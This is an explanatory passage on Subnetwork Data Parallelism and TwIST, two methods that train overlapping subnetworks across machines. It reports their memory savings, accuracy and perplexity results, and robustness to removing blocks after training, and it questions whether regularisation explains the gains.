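Some methods train subnetworks to save memory, with regularisation only as a possible side effect. Training on several machines normally requires each one to hold the whole network. In Subnetwork Data Parallelism, which Singh, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Model Parallelism With Subnetwork Data Parallelism*, introduced, each machine holds only some of the blocks, attention heads or channels:

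1. Before training, assign each machine a subnetwork. The subnetworks overlap, and they stay the same throughout training.
2. At each step, every machine computes a gradient for its own subnetwork on its own minibatch.
3. For each weight, average the gradients from the machines that hold it, and update the weight.

With eight machines, training lowers the average loss over eight fixed subnetworks. This objective has a penalty like dropout's but no dropout noise, because every step uses all eight masks. In a second version, each machine computes the output with the full network and masks only the gradient, which removes the penalty too.

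Singh and colleagues trained a language model with 1.1 billion weights using 22 of its 32 blocks on each machine. Compared with ordinary training, memory use was 28% lower, validation loss was 2.437 instead of 2.452, and average accuracy on five tasks was 45.7% instead of 44.8%.

Regularisation is unlikely to explain this gain, because the version that masks only the gradient reached the same loss of 2.437 without any penalty. All the comparisons used equal amounts of computation, so methods that needed less computation per step could train for more steps. Training with 22 blocks took about 40% more steps than ordinary training, which could easily account for a difference of 0.015.

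The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 are more suggestive. This network has eight blocks, and ordinary training made 200 passes through the data.

| Blocks on each machine | Accuracy, subnetwork computes the output | Accuracy, full network computes the output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary training) | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 7 | 70.1% | 67.3% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 61.9% |
| 4 | 36.2% | 59.9% |
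| 3 | 7.0% | 58.7% |

With seven blocks, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points when the subnetworks computed the output and fell by 1.3 points when the full network did. Only the first version has a penalty, and the data repeat many times, so this result is expected if the penalty regularises. But Singh and colleagues note that the first version also trained for more steps, and a comparison with equal numbers of steps would be needed to rule out the extra training as the cause.

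The first version collapses with fewer blocks. A likely reason is that the full network never runs during training. With three blocks per machine, the full network has almost three times as many active blocks as any subnetwork used in training, and the method does not rescale the blocks to compensate.

### Removing parts after training

A penalty on deletion cost should produce networks that still work after losing some of their parts. *TwIST* (Menezes, Su and colleagues, 2025) directly tests this. It also trains subnetworks on separate machines, but it draws new ones every 15 minibatches. Each layer's attention heads form 12 blocks, and its feed-forward units form another 12. A central copy of the network sends each machine a random selection of blocks, collects them after training, and averages any that several machines trained. The first two and last two layers stay whole.

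To keep activations at their usual size, TwIST multiplies a subnetwork's outputs by the square root of the ratio of total blocks to kept blocks. With 4 of 12 blocks kept, the factor is √3 ≈ 1.73, whereas standard dropout would use 3. The average output over masks is therefore about 58% of the full layer's, so the full network is not the average of its subnetworks.

Menezes and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 124 million weights, for three passes through WikiText-103. They then removed blocks at random and measured perplexity on test text without further training. For comparison, they pruned an ordinarily trained network with SparseGPT, which selects individual weights to remove and adjusts the rest to preserve each layer's output.

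| Blocks kept, of 12 | Ordinary training, random removal | Ordinary training, SparseGPT | TwIST, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.19 | 16.60 | 19.67 |
| 6 | 176.71 | 19.11 | 21.32 |
| 4 | 974.31 | 31.64 | 23.14 |
| 3 | 2,587.42 | 58.16 | 24.86 |

As predicted, randomly removing blocks ruined the ordinary network but did little harm to the one trained with TwIST. The TwIST network's loss also varied very little with which blocks were removed, as one would expect if training had spread the computation over many blocks.

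How well a network tolerates losing blocks depends on how many blocks training removes at a time. A network trained with 10 of its 12 blocks at a time had a perplexity of 17.97 when tested with 10 blocks, but 60.05 with 4. A network trained with 4 blocks at a time had a perplexity between 21.76 and 23.14 at every size tested. When training removes few blocks at once, the effective loss contains little information about the effect of removing many together.

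That network's tolerance came with higher perplexity. Even with 10 blocks, its perplexity was at least 21.76, compared with 17.97 for the network trained at that size. An ordinarily trained network did even better after SparseGPT removed a third of the weights in its blocks. These results give no sign that training small subnetworks improved generalisation. With only three passes through the data, there may have been little overfitting to correct.

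Menezes and colleagues suggest that the changing subnetworks help training avoid sharp minima, but they measured perplexity, memory and speed, not curvature. TwIST directly trains the network to predict well with blocks missing, so the network's tolerance of missing blocks can be explained without flatness.
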